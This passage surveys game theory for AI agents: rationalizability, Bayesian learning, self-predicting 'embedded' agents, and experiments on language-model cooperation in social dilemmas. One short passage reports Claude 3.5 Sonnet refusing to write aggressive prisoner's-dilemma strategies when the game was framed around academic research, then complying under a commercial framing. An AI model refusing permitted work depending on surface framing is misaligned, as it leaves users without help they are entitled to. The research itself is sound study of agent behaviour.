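In 1984 Douglas Bernheim and David Pearce independently worked out how much follows from rationality alone. A strategy is rationalizable if it is a best response to some belief about the other players that gives weight only to rationalizable strategies. To find these strategies, one deletes every strategy that is not a best response to any belief, then repeats this on the smaller game that remains until there is nothing left to delete.

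In Conitzer and Oesterheld's game, two agents each pick a quality level from 0 to 7. Level 7 is never a best response, because level 6 does better against a partner at 6 or 7, and if the partner is certain to choose a level below 6, some lower level does better still. Once both agents have ruled out level 7, level 6 is never a best response for the same reason, and after seven deletions only level 0 remains.

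Harsanyi's information settles this game, but each deletion requires the agent to be sure of one more thing about its partner's reasoning. If it expects the partner to stop deleting early and pick level 5, its best response is level 4, which gives it 8, compared with 4 from level 0.

In other games, assuming that both agents are rational doesn't rule out any choice. Suppose two agents each choose one of two message formats, and each gets 1 if the formats match and nothing otherwise. Either format is a best response to the belief that the other agent will use it. The agents could therefore choose different formats and get nothing, even though both chose rationally. A Nash equilibrium excludes this outcome because it also requires the agents' beliefs about each other to be correct, which rationality alone doesn't guarantee.

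In the prisoner's dilemma, only defection is rationalizable, but the definition of rationalizability assumes that the other agent is as likely to cooperate if you cooperate (p_C) as if you defect (p_D). If these probabilities can differ, cooperation can also be a best response, so it can't be eliminated in the first round of deletion.

Several theorists have looked for a middle position. Nau and McCardle (1990), in *Coherent Behavior in Games*, proposed a definition of rational play that is closer to decision theory, partly in answer to Kadane and Larkey. Aumann and Dreze (2008), in *Rational Expectations in Games*, accept that a player's beliefs depend on the real-life context as well as the game's formal description. They call her expected payoff rational if the players have a common prior and common knowledge of rationality. When one player's gain is the other's loss, only one expectation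 is rational. Other games can have several, which Aumann and Dreze characterise using correlated equilibria, in which a device privately recommends a move to each player and nobody gains by ignoring it. In the standard prisoner's dilemma, a player would always ignore a recommendation to cooperate, because defecting gains her 1 more whatever the other player does. The only rational expectation is therefore 1, the payoff when both defect.

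### Learning from a partner's moves

Repeated play can make beliefs correct without anyone assuming that they are. Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved the best-known result in 1993. Each player begins with a list of strategies that the other might be using and a probability for each. After every round, the players update these probabilities by Bayes' rule. They choose a best response to their current beliefs, taking future rounds into account. Suppose each player's initial beliefs contain what game theorists call a grain of truth, meaning that they give some positive probability, however small, to the strategy the other is really using. Then the players' predictions become accurate, and their play comes close to a Nash equilibrium of the rest of the game.

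An agent can become confident that its partner is using a particular strategy even if it first thought that strategy unlikely. Suppose an agent gives a 1% probability to its partner playing tit-for-tat and 99% to its partner choosing each move by coin toss. If the next ten moves all fit tit-for-tat, the agent is now 91% confident that its partner is playing it, because coin tosses had only a 1 in 1,024 chance of producing those moves.

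The players learn to predict what will happen, but they may never find out how the others would have responded to different moves. Suppose an agent's partner defects in the first round and then copies the agent's previous move. The agent believes the partner always defects, so it always defects too. The two then defect forever, and neither sees anything that contradicts its beliefs. If the chance of another round is above 1/2, the agent would have done better to cooperate from the start.

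Kalai and Lehrer called such a situation a subjective equilibrium, in which each player makes a best response to its own beliefs and those beliefs correctly predict what it will observe. They proved that in a repeated game where everyone sees every move, a subjective equilibrium always produces the same observed play as some Nash equilibrium. In this example, that is the equilibrium in which both players always defect. So the theorem makes accurate predictions likely, but it doesn't guarantee that players will discover that cooperation would have left them better off.

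### Why a grain of truth is hard to guarantee

Making the list of strategies long does not guarantee a grain of truth, because the other player is learning too. Suppose each player thinks that the other bases every move only on the previous round. To discover which such rule the other is following, a player has to keep track of many earlier rounds. Its own moves then depend on more than the previous round, so its strategy is not on the other player's list.

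*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) explains why adding the missing strategy doesn't solve this. If the first player adds the second player's strategy to its list, its beliefs change, and so does its best response, which may not be on the second player's list. If the second player then adds that strategy, its own best response changes, and the first player's list is out of date again. The players need lists that already contain the best responses to beliefs over those same lists.

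John Nachbar showed in papers from 1997 and 2005 that the difficulty arises in a large class of repeated games. If players' beliefs let them learn to predict any strategy in a varied enough set, at least one player will have no best response within that set. Kalai and Lehrer's theorem is still correct, but its main condition may be very hard to meet when players model each other.

### Agents that predict themselves

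Meulemans and colleagues, most of them at Google, instead criticize how the standard theory treats an agent's own strategy. In that theory, an agent has beliefs about its environment, including the other agents in it, but treats its own strategy as separate. Because the other agents are trying to predict the agent, it has to see itself as they do, as part of the world, in order to predict them well.

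Their agents therefore have beliefs about whole "universes". A universe, in this sense, is a complete description of how the agent and everything around it behave. The agent gives each possible universe a probability and repeats three steps:

1. It works out, for each available action, what it should expect to observe if it takes that action, and chooses the action with the highest expected total reward.
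2. It observes what happens.
3. It updates its probabilities on both the observation and its own action.

This agent treats both its observation and its own action as evidence about which universe it is in, whereas an ordinary Bayesian agent would update only on the observation. If many of the likely universes contain another agent that runs the same program, the action is also evidence about what that agent will do.

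These agents follow EDT, so a causal decision theorist would reject their decision rule. Meulemans and colleagues say they use it because it makes new forms of cooperation possible and because current AI models estimate conditional probabilities but can't easily represent causal interventions.

### Cooperation as a subjective embedded equilibrium

Kalai and Lehrer's subjective equilibrium has a counterpart for these agents, which also builds on Spohn's dependency equilibria. In a **subjective embedded equilibrium**:

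- each agent's strategy is a best response to its own beliefs, where its action counts as evidence about the other agents;
- each agent's beliefs correctly predict what will actually happen.

Mutual cooperation in a single prisoner's dilemma can meet both conditions. Suppose each agent gives a tiny probability ε to both defecting and 1 − ε to both cooperating, which leaves no probability for the outcomes where only one cooperates. Then p_C is 1 and p_D is 0, as in Spohn's cooperative equilibrium, so cooperating is best however small ε becomes. In the limit, both agents cooperate and each is certain that both will.

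The limit is necessary because, as in the centipede game, ordinary probability theory doesn't settle what to believe after an event with probability zero. The result depends on how the limit is taken. Suppose the agent gives the probability ε to defecting alone instead of to mutual defection. It still becomes certain of mutual cooperation as ε shrinks, but p_D is now 1, so defecting would be worth 3 and mutual cooperation is no longer an equilibrium. Two agents could therefore make the same correct prediction about what will happen and still disagree about whether to cooperate, and nothing they observe while cooperating could show which is right.

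Meulemans and colleagues also define an embedded equilibrium, as distinct from a subjective embedded equilibrium, in which all the agents use the same distribution over possible universes to judge what would follow from an untried action. Under suitable assumptions about what would follow, every Nash equilibrium is also an embedded equilibrium. The reverse is false, because mutual cooperation can be an embedded equilibrium without being a Nash equilibrium. The shared distribution comes from outside the game, for example from the knowledge that two agents are copies.

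### How two copies can learn to cooperate

A second example shows how agents could acquire such beliefs. Two identical agents play the prisoner's dilemma repeatedly but care only about the current round, so reciprocity gives them no reason to cooperate. Neither knows that the other is a copy. Each initially assigns probability α to its partner using the same strategy, and probability 1 − α to its partner's strategy being an independent random draw from the same pool as its own.

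The partner's current move depends on the agent's only if the partner is a copy, so p_C − p_D equals the probability that the partner is a copy. The agent should cooperate when this probability exceeds the usual threshold of 1/2.

Suppose α is 25%. Both agents defect in the first round, and each sees that their moves matched. A copy was certain to match, while a stranger might not have, so each becomes more confident that it faces a copy. Let m be the chance that a strategy drawn from the pool would have defected in every round so far. The probability of a copy is now α / (α + (1 − α)m). If m falls from 1 to 0.6, 0.4 and 0.3 over the first three rounds, the agents' beliefs develop as follows:

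| Rounds of mutual defection so far | m | Probability of a copy | Next move |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | Defect |
| 1 | 0.6 | 0.36 | Defect |
| 2 | 0.4 | 0.45 | Defect |
| 3 | 0.3 | 0.53 | Cooperate |

Both agents switch to cooperation in the fourth round. Their moves continue to match, so neither has a reason to switch back.

The outcome depends on the agents' initial beliefs. In general, they cooperate when α > m/(1 + m). If a fifth of the pool always defects against a defector, m never falls below 0.2, so α has to be above 1/6 for cooperation ever to begin. With α at 10%, the same two agents would defect forever, which is also a subjective embedded equilibrium. If the agents think that 90% of strategies always defect against a defector, they learn very little from defecting together, and α must be above 47%.

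Here an agent's choice still gives it evidence about the other agent's choice, despite the worry that self-knowledge removes such evidence. After many rounds of cooperation, each agent is nearly certain that it will cooperate again, but p_C − p_D is still the probability that it faces a copy. If it defected, it would have to conclude that its program was not what it had thought, and a copy would be running that program too.

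### The convergence theorem

Meulemans and colleagues prove that such agents approach a subjective embedded equilibrium in any infinitely repeated game in which everyone sees every move and knows their own payoffs. They make three assumptions:

- **A grain of truth.** Each agent gives positive probability to the universe it is really in, including its own strategy and everyone else's.
- **A grain of uncertainty.** No agent ever completely rules out a possible sequence of moves, so it always has a definite belief about what would follow from each action.
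- **Best responses.** Each agent chooses the best action given its beliefs, with its action counted as evidence.

For any ε above zero, there is then a time after which, with probability greater than 1 − ε, the agents play an ε-subjective embedded equilibrium of the rest of the game. In such an equilibrium, every agent's strategy is exactly optimal given its beliefs, and those beliefs are within ε of correct. If all the agents began with the same beliefs, their play also comes close to an embedded equilibrium in the stronger, shared sense.

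The theorem says nothing about which equilibrium they will reach. As with the folk theorem, cooperation is possible, and so is permanent defection.

Kalai and Lehrer's result is a special case. Suppose an agent's initial beliefs treat its own strategy and its partner's as independent, as they would if α were zero in the example. The agent then learns nothing new about its partner from its own move, and it behaves exactly like an ordinary Bayesian agent. If all the agents are like this and meet the first two assumptions, their play approaches a Nash equilibrium. So the new kind of cooperation comes entirely from the initial link between an agent's beliefs about itself and its beliefs about others.

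### Why an agent might expect others to resemble it

Agents often resemble each other, either because they share a base model or because similar problems led them to similar methods. An agent that knows this might form beliefs about the others by using itself as a model, even if it has never seen them act.

Meulemans and colleagues measure the strength of such a link by taking the probability that the agent gives to a particular combination of its own strategy and its surroundings, and dividing it by what that probability would be if the two were independent. The logarithm of this ratio is the degree of similarity.

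Suppose α is 25% and the agent thinks there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that a certain strategy is its own. If it assumed independence, it would put the chance that both players use that strategy at one in a million. Its probability is instead about 251 times as high, which is 8 bits of similarity. This also affects how quickly the agent can learn, because the upper limit on its total prediction error depends on the probability it first gave to the truth. If both players use this strategy, the limit is about 12 bits, compared with 20 for an agent that assumes independence. If they use different strategies, the limit is 0.4 bits higher than under independence. The actual differences in error could be smaller than these differences in limits. But averaged over the universes it thinks possible, an agent that allows for similarity never predicts worse than one that ignores it.

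A more ambitious answer relies on simplicity. The Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives a universe whose shortest program is K bits long a weight of 2 to the power −K, so each extra bit halves the weight. A program for a universe with two identical agents needs to describe the agent only once. Meulemans and colleagues prove that a Solomonoff prior always links the agent's strategy to its environment, whichever programming language the agent uses to measure length, and that some of these links are arbitrarily strong.

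The theorem doesn't establish that α is large, although they suggest that it supports this. Any particular pair of identical agents is far more probable than any particular pair of different agents of similar complexity, but there are vastly more pairs of different agents. How the total probabilities of the two groups compare depends on the programming language, so a preference for simplicity can't by itself guarantee that α will be high enough for cooperation. Knowing that a partner runs the same base model would be much better evidence for a high α.

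### Reflective oracles

The theorem still assumes a grain of truth, and this assumption runs into the same circularity. An ideal agent might consider every universe that a computer program could produce. But no computer program can find the best action given so many possibilities, so a universe that contains two such agents is not among those either agent considers.

In 2015 Benja Fallenstein and colleagues found a way around this with a theoretical device called a reflective oracle. It answers questions about programs, such as whether a program will output 1 with a probability greater than p. Because the programs may themselves consult the oracle, a paradox can arise. A program could query the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with a probability above 1/2, then output 0 if the answer is yes and 1 if the answer is no, so either fixed answer would be wrong.

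The oracle avoids the contradiction by answering at random when the true probability exactly equals p. For this program it tosses a fair coin, so the program outputs 1 exactly half the time and neither answer is false. Fallenstein and colleagues proved that an oracle can do this consistently for all such programs at once. Agents with access to such an oracle can then have beliefs about universes that contain agents like themselves, without an endless chain of predictions about each other's predictions.

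In 2016, Jan Leike and colleagues used the oracle to solve the grain-of-truth problem for agents that treat themselves as separate from their environment. Meulemans and colleagues extend the solution to agents that predict themselves. They also construct an alternative oracle that answers questions directly about the agents' own predictions. It deals more cleanly with programs that never finish, but it requires every agent to start with the same prior and allows only approximate planning.

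So agents that model each other can have a grain of truth, at least in theory. But no computer could run these agents, and they must all consult the same oracle. Because the oracle's answers are consistent from the start, much of the consistency between the agents' beliefs comes from the oracle. Meulemans and colleagues leave open how agents could achieve this consistency without a shared oracle.

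### When agents never test their beliefs

In a repeated prisoner's dilemma, the agents know their payoffs and see every move. In more realistic settings they also have to learn what their actions are worth, and wrong beliefs can then do more harm. An agent that wrongly believes any change in its behaviour would lead to disaster never changes, so it never discovers its mistake. Meulemans and colleagues prove that in such settings any set of deterministic strategies can be a subjective embedded equilibrium, given suitable beliefs about actions that nobody takes. An agent that treats its actions as evidence may be especially prone to such false beliefs, because it can take deviating itself as a sign that it lives in a bad world.

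In these settings, an ordinary Bayesian agent can also come to cooperate with its copy if it believes that its environment contains a mechanism that copies its move. This belief is false because the partner chooses independently, but the agent sees no evidence against it as long as their moves match. An observer who sees only the cooperation cannot tell whether the agent reasoned from similarity or held this false belief.

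Agents could escape such traps by trying actions that look bad. But random exploration can cause irreversible harm, and Meulemans and colleagues regard safe exploration as an open problem.

### From ideal agents to present models

The theorems apply to agents that update perfectly on a single unbroken history. Meulemans and colleagues see a resemblance between these agents and today's large AI models, which learn to predict sequences that can include both their own actions and their observations. A model of this kind can predict other predictors without simulating them in an endless loop. Meulemans and colleagues suggest that many agents built on the same model might coordinate with very little communication.

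This remains a conjecture. Developers train such models by making many small adjustments on batches of data, and nobody has shown that this approximates Bayesian updating from a prior that favours simplicity. A real model will probably lack a grain of truth, since it can't represent every universe that the theory requires. Nobody knows how much of the theory holds when predictions are only approximately right. The proofs also cover only agents that plan ahead in particular ways. Meulemans and colleagues show that agents that always plan a fixed number of steps ahead can fail to converge on the best response, even when they have a grain of truth.

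The theory suggests measuring p_C − p_D. A researcher could estimate it by asking a model to predict another instance's move, once after the model has cooperated and once after it has defected, and taking the difference between the two predictions. A 2026 follow-up applied the idea to foundation models, and other researchers have trained agents to infer a partner's strategy from its play.

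## Experiments with language models in cooperation games

Researchers can study how a language model cooperates without first working out what it believes. They describe a game in a prompt, ask the model for a move, and count how often it cooperates. The games are mostly social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma, in which everyone ends up worse off when each player makes the best choice for themselves than when all cooperate.

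### Six models in four dilemmas

In CoopEval, Tewolde and colleagues kept the models and games the same and changed only the cooperation mechanism, meaning the rules or information that might let self-interested players cooperate. They tested Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5.2, GPT-4o, Qwen3-30B and two versions of Gemini 3 Flash, one that reasons before it answers and one that doesn't. The models played four games:

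- **Prisoner's dilemma.** The payoffs are 3, 2, 1 and 0, as in the standard game.
- **Public goods.** Three players each keep a point or put it in a pot. The pot grows by half and the players split it equally, so a contributor gets back only half of its own point.
- **Traveler's dilemma.** Two sellers each name a price from 2 to 5. If the prices differ, the lower seller gets its price plus 2, and the other gets that same price minus 2. Each seller wants to undercut the other slightly, so both end up at 2.
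- **Trust.** An investor decides whether to entrust more money to a partner. The partner decides whether to share the returns without seeing what the investor did.

The researchers told every model to maximise its own points. They gave the moves meaningless labels and left out the games' names. The models made more than 50,000 decisions, playing against each other and against copies of themselves.

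With repetition, a model kept the same partner, and each round had an 80% chance of leading to another. With reputation, it met a new partner each round and saw a record of that partner's recent games. A fuller record also covered the games of the partner's earlier partners. For mediation and contracts, the models proposed mediators or contracts and voted on which to use. Tewolde and colleagues' theorem about contracts and mediators also covers repetition and reputation if further rounds are likely enough, so all four mechanisms permit full cooperation in equilibrium.

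The table shows the average scores. Players score 0 if everyone defects and 1 if everyone cooperates.

| Mechanism | Prisoner's dilemma | Public goods | Traveler's dilemma | Trust | All four |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 | 0.072 |
| **Repetition** | 0.77 | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.89 | 0.587 |
| **Reputation, partner's record only** | 0.41 | 0.17 | 0.04 | 0.67 | 0.321 |
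| **Reputation, fuller record** | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 | 0.43 | 0.227 |
| **Mediation** | 0.83 | 0.47 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.695 |
| **Contracts** | 0.84 | 0.88 | 0.71 | 0.78 | 0.801 |

Without a mechanism, the recent models defected almost every time. GPT-4o, an older model from 2024, cooperated about half the time in most of the games. As a result, it scored −0.132, lower than if every player had defected.

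Repetition worked well in the prisoner's dilemma and the trust game but much less well in the other two games, where GPT-5.2, GPT-4o and Qwen often defected in the first round, before anyone had given them a reason to.

### Why some mechanisms worked better

One explanation is that the mechanisms differ in how much a player has to believe about its partner. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player has reason to cooperate under a good contract whatever it believes about its partner. It has reason to delegate to a good mediator if it sees some chance that its partner will delegate too. With repetition and an 80% chance of another round, it has to think its partner is more than 25% likely to be a reciprocator. With reputation, it has to guess how strangers will interpret its record. The prisoner's dilemma scores follow the same order, though contracts and mediation score nearly the same.

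In *A Science of Cooperation Infrastructure*, Tewolde suggests that models may also find some mechanisms easier to understand than others. A contract states the new incentives, while a reputation system gives the model a history to interpret. The fuller reputation record produced less cooperation than the simpler one, so the extra information may have been unhelpful. He points out that CoopEval tests only one or two versions of each mechanism. For example, the models had no way to agree on what should count as good conduct in a partner's record, and a reputation system with a shared standard might do better.

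Oddly, the models in the reputation games also cooperated less with partners who had just cooperated than with partners who had no record yet. They cooperated more when further rounds were less likely, the opposite of what theory predicts.

Mediation and contracts depended on the quality of the proposals, but one good proposal was often enough for the whole group. In most games, the players all approved at least one proposal 70% to 90% of the time. GPT-4o and Qwen often failed to delegate even when the winning mediator was good, which explains much of the gap between mediation and contracts.

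Contracts sometimes divided the gains very unevenly. With contracts, the non-reasoning version of Gemini scored 1.138, more than it would have got from full cooperation, while Claude scored 0.557. In the public goods game, Claude averaged 0.85 points, less than the 1 point each player gets when everyone defects. Tewolde and colleagues describe Claude as sometimes "overly nice". But they ran each combination only three times, and Claude's result in that game varied widely between runs.

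### The reasons models state

The researchers used GPT-5.2 to look for fifteen kinds of justification in the models' written reasoning. The most common justifications for cooperating under each mechanism were maximising one's own payoff and playing an equilibrium strategy. The models almost never mentioned beating the other player, avoiding unequal outcomes or following social norms.

Under the repetition and reputation mechanisms, the models' reasoning often referred to trust or to how their moves would influence other players. Under reputation, 58% of the reasoning expressed uncertainty about the other players' intentions or strategies, far more than under any other mechanism.

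The prompt told the models to maximise their own points, so their talk of self-interest partly repeats the instruction. The reasons they gave may also not be what produced their moves. GPT-4o sometimes recognised that one move was dominant but still chose at random to "stay unpredictable". At least some of its cooperation in one-shot games therefore seems to come from confusion about the game rather than goodwill.

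### Selection for payoff

People may copy or keep using the agents that earn the most. To simulate this, Tewolde and colleagues started with equal shares of the six models and let the more successful ones become more common over 1,000 steps.

| Mechanism | Score with equal shares | Score after selection |
|---|---|---|
| **None** | 0.072 | 0.021 |
| **Repetition** | 0.587 | 0.992 |
| **Mediation** | 0.695 | 1.000 |
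| **Contracts** | 0.801 | 0.999 |

They could not run this calculation for reputation, where partners change every round. Selection removed GPT-4o, the only model that often cooperated, when there was no mechanism, but with a mechanism it removed the models that failed to cooperate when cooperating was to their advantage. In the public goods game with contracts, Qwen's payoff fell from second-highest in the original mix of models to second-lowest by the end, after selection had changed its partners.

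This is good evidence that the mechanisms can reward cooperation among these six models. It is weaker evidence about what would happen if developers trained a new model to exploit the others, because selection was limited to the existing models.

### Does stronger reasoning reduce cooperation?

Two studies from 2025, both reported by Tewolde, suggest that language models optimised for stronger reasoning cooperate less. Li and Shirado found this in social dilemmas, and Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues found that reasoning models become free-riders in repeated public goods games.

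CoopEval complicates this, because Qwen and the non-reasoning version of Gemini also defected almost every time. Tewolde and colleagues speculate that developers now train all recent models on written reasoning, including those that answer immediately. If so, training on reasoning could still cause defection in models that don't reason before they answer. Comparing GPT-4o with the newer models can't settle this, because they differ in many other ways.

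The reasoning version of Gemini scored 0.627 with repetition and 0.868 with mediation, while the non-reasoning version scored 0.650 and 0.853, so reasoning made little difference for this model. The older GPT-4o scored only 0.243 with mediation, so better models seem to defect more when defection gives them a higher payoff and to cooperate more when cooperation does.

### Is defection in a one-shot game a mistake?

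CoopEval told each model to maximise its own points, and CDT recommends defection in the one-shot prisoner's dilemma, so it is hard to call defection a mistake.

EDT probably recommends defecting too. A sixth of the match-ups in the two-player games paired a model with a copy of itself, but the prompt mentioned only "another player". Even if a model knew this proportion, expected a copy to match its move, and thought that all other partners chose independently, the gap between p_C and p_D would be about 1/6, far below the 1/2 needed for cooperation. The recent models nearly always make the same move as each other, but only because they all defect. As in Sobel's objection to Lewis, a high rate of agreement doesn't show what the partner would have done if the model had cooperated.

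Defection can still be a failure by another standard. If a person sends an agent to deal with a neighbour's agent and cares about the neighbour, "maximise your own points" was the wrong instruction. The designer of a platform where many agents meet may care about the total points of all the agents, which mutual defection keeps low. Tewolde and colleagues consider this a safety problem and try to solve it by changing the game, because a designer often can't control what each user tells an agent to do.

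### Repeated games and the chance of another round

Akata, Schulz and colleagues (2025), in *Playing repeated games with large language models*, had GPT-4 and four other models of its time play 1,224 ten-round games of various kinds. In the prisoner's dilemma, with payoffs of 10, 8, 5 and 0, two copies of GPT-4 cooperated in every round, although both had been told when the game would end. But once a partner defected, GPT-4 never cooperated with it again, a pattern resembling grim trigger.

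The researchers call GPT-4 unforgiving, but it scored well. It earned 90 points against a partner that defected in the first round and cooperated in the other nine. It would have earned 72 if it had returned to cooperation straight away. When the researchers told GPT-4 in advance how this partner would behave, it defected in all ten rounds, which is worth 95 points.

GPT-4 did not adjust when the researchers changed the chance of another round. In theory, this chance should matter a great deal. Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025), in *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, tested it in tournaments where language models played against each other and against classic strategies such as tit-for-tat. The payoffs were 5, 3, 1 and 0, for which cooperating with a grim-trigger partner is worthwhile only if the chance of another round is at least 50%. The table shows how often the two more advanced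 models cooperated:

| Chance that the game ends after each round | Gemini 2.5 Flash | GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 85% | 88% |
| 25% | 77% | 87% |
| 75% | 2% | 96% |

As the theory recommends, Gemini mostly cooperated when the future was long enough to make cooperation worthwhile and almost always defected when it wasn't. GPT-4o mini cooperated most when it had the least to gain by cooperating.

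After each phase of a tournament, the more successful players became more common. When games had a 75% chance of ending after each round, Gemini went from 2 of the 24 players to 16, and GPT-4o mini disappeared after the second phase. The exact rates are uncertain because Payne and Alloui-Cros ran each tournament only once, and GPT-4o mini's figure of 96% comes from a small number of very short games. Gemini's increase is so large that it is unlikely to be due to chance.

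In CoopEval, raising the chance of another round from 70% to 90% made little difference to cooperation in repeated games. All those values are above the 50% threshold, so the result is compatible with Gemini's sharp drop in cooperation at 25%.

### Large groups

Reciprocity is harder in a large group, where a player who punishes one defector may also hurt everyone else. Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) studied groups of up to 256 players in *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*. To keep this affordable, they had models write strategies in plain language and turn them into code instead of choosing every move. Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite and GPT-5.4 Mini wrote 9,216 strategies in total.

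Half the prompts asked for a selfish strategy and half for one that favoured the group. Across all possible histories in a short public goods game, Claude's group-favouring strategies cooperated 68% of the time and its selfish ones 8%. For GPT-5.4 Mini, the figures were 67% and 9%.

The researchers then simulated 512 users, each with a model and one of the two instructions, who tended to copy users with higher payoffs. The strategies played three games of 20 rounds each. In the first, players contributed to a public good. In the second, at least half the group had to contribute to prevent a disaster, and in the third, players drew on a shared resource that could run out. The table shows the groups' total payoff at the end, from 0% for the worst possible total to 100% for the best:

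| Group size | Public good | Disaster prevention | Shared resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| **4** | 65% | 57% | 91% |
| **64** | 4% | 23% | 15% |

In groups of 64, at most 19% of users still had the collective instruction by the end. Cooperation survives better in small groups partly because some happen to contain only cooperative players, who then do well enough that others copy them.

In the public goods game, however, the incentive to free-ride also grew with the group. The researchers doubled the pot at every group size and divided it equally, so a player who contributed one point got back half a point in a group of four but only 1/32 of a point in a group of 64. In all three games, players saw only how many others had cooperated, so they couldn't identify the defectors. A real system that kept individual records might do better, though reputation had weak results in CoopEval.

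### Contributions that ignore the risk

A model may cooperate without responding to its situation. Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, using a game in which six players try to prevent a shared disaster. Each player starts with 40 units and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 in each of ten rounds. If their contributions reach a total of 120, the players keep whatever they have left. Otherwise, the disaster destroys all their savings with probability p.

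If each player contributes an equal share of the target, 20 units, each keeps 20. If nobody contributes, each player expects to keep 40(1 − p). On average, the group therefore does better contributing nothing when p is below 1/2 and reaching the target exactly when p is above 1/2.

The study covered 3,950 games with five models. In groups of copies of the same model, four of the five contributed about 20 units at every level of risk above zero. Four of the five also contributed when the risk was zero, where contributing loses the player money and helps nobody. Neither concern for others nor fear of risk can explain those contributions.

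The original prompt said that the group "must" reach the target, so the models might have been following that instruction. But removing this and other loaded wording made little difference. Contributions at zero risk fell sharply for most models only when the researchers added that nothing mattered to the player except its own final payoff. The table gives the average contribution per player:

| Model | No risk, original prompt | No risk, goal stated | 10% risk, goal stated | 90% risk, goal stated |
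|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 20.9 | 0.3 | 19.8 | 20.2 |
| **Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite** | 20.0 | 1.4 | 20.2 | 20.0 |
| **GPT-5.6 Luna** | 0.0 | 0.2 | 7.7 | 20.1 |
| **Qwen3-235B** | 18.0 | 4.8 | 6.4 | 10.1 |
| **Grok 4.20** | 37.4 | 36.7 | 36.7 | 38.7 |

Even when the goal was stated, only GPT-5.6 Luna moved from a small contribution at low risk to an equal share at high risk. Claude and Gemini each contributed the same amount at 10% risk as at 90%. A player who greatly fears losing everything might do that, so this result alone doesn't prove that they made a mistake.

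In separate questions using the original prompt, Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.6 Luna mostly identified which choice paid more on average. Their answers changed with the risk, but their contributions barely changed. Evidently, a model can answer a question about a game correctly and not act on that answer when playing.

The models responded to each other to some extent. When the other five players were scripts that never contributed, the target was out of reach, so any contribution was wasted. Claude and GPT-5.6 Luna contributed about 8 units each before stopping. Some early contributions make sense as a way to learn how the partners behave, but Qwen and Grok each contributed more than 11 units after the target had become unreachable.

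Mixed groups failed in ways that testing one model alone would not reveal. Six copies of Gemini always contributed exactly enough to reach the target. When Qwen replaced one of them, the group succeeded in only 11 of 30 games, because Qwen usually contributed nothing in the last round.

Huynh and colleagues also simulated selection and found that population size mattered, even though every group had six players. When the whole population was a single group, whoever contributed least always earned more than the rest, so selection favoured Qwen. At 90% risk, groups then reached the target 47% of the time, compared with 76% for models picked at random. In a population of 30, with groups drawn at random, selection favoured Gemini's strategy of contributing an equal share when the risk was 50% or 90%. The larger population therefore helped, whereas larger groups made outcomes worse in Willis and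 colleagues' simulations.

### Payoff size, language and wording

Huynh, Dao-Sy and colleagues (2026) found in *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* that multiplying all the payoffs in a game by the same positive number affects how language models play, though it shouldn't if the payoffs are utilities. GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Haiku and Mistral Large played 1,800 ten-round prisoner's dilemmas in five languages. The payoffs were penalties to minimize, and the researchers multiplied them by 0.1, 1 or 10. They then used a classifier to match each player's moves to a known strategy.

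As the penalties rose a hundredfold, the share of GPT-4o players that always defected fell from about 49% to 21%. Mistral Large's behavior hardly changed. The overall effect was modest but statistically clear.

The researchers contrast this with an evolutionary model in which higher stakes lead to more defection. In that model, larger payoffs make players more likely to copy whoever is doing better, so it predicts how a population changes over time and doesn't imply that a single player should defect more when the stakes are higher.

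The language of the prompts also affected the strategies, even though native speakers had checked that the prompts were equivalent. In Arabic, 30% of players always defected, compared with 22% in English. Strategies that respond to the partner, such as tit-for-tat, made up 38% of the total in Arabic and 50% in English. Two people who give the same model the same task in different languages may therefore get agents that cooperate differently.

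Small changes in wording can have large effects or none, and it is hard to predict which. Akata and colleagues changed the order and names of the options and replaced points with dollars or coins. GPT-4 still did not forgive in every version except two that used coins. But it began to cooperate again when they told it that other players sometimes make mistakes. In the disaster game, removing two hints about splitting the target equally left three models' contributions almost unchanged but raised Qwen's from 18.4 to 34.7 units.

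The setting of a game can matter as much as its payoffs. In *Will Systems of LLM Agents Cooperate*, Willis, Du and colleagues (2025) asked Claude 3.5 Sonnet to write aggressive strategies for a prisoner's dilemma in which academic researchers could share or hide their findings, and it often refused. It complied when they moved the same dilemma to commercial engineering.

### Familiar games without real stakes

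The prisoner's dilemma appears in many textbooks and articles, so language models have probably seen a lot of advice about it in training. In CoopEval, the models performed best in this game, and Tewolde and colleagues suspect this is because it is simple or common in the training data. Hiding the names of the game and its moves doesn't remove this advantage, since a model can still recognise the payoffs.

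Willis and colleagues also presented the dilemma as a story without game theory terms, for example as a negotiation over trade protocols. ChatGPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet still produced strategies that seemed to come from game theory.

Payne and Alloui-Cros argue that memorised answers were of little use in their tournaments, because games ended at random and some opponents were other language models. These conditions probably did prevent models from copying a known sequence of moves, but a model could still use general advice that is standard in the literature, such as to cooperate when the game is likely to continue and to defect when it isn't, which is how Gemini played. Such knowledge could be useful outside the laboratory, but only if the model notices that it is in a dilemma, which in a matrix game is clear from the listed payoffs.

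The points in these games also can't be exchanged for anything. When people play for cash, a researcher can assume that they want the money. A language model's only evident reason to want points is an instruction in the prompt, which may be why stating the goal made such a difference in the disaster game. An agent that spends its user's budget will usually have a task but no list of payoffs, so it must work out what its user would gain or lose if it cooperated.

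## Experiments that tell language models how similar the other player is

The CoopEval prompts mentioned only "another player", so the models had little reason to think that a partner's move depended on their own. Other researchers have kept the one-shot prisoner's dilemma but told the models how similar the two players are. This information changes neither the payoffs nor what a player can influence, so CDT recommends defecting however similar the players are. EDT recommends cooperating once they are similar enough.

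### Nine models and a stated score

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) gave nine models the standard game and told each to maximise its own points. They also told each model that the other agent's decision-making was X% similar to its own, with X ranging from 0 to 100 in steps of ten. They defined this as how similarly the two reason and reach conclusions when they face the same strategic problem, and added that the other agent saw the same information. Each model answered with a probability for each move, ten times at each level of similarity.

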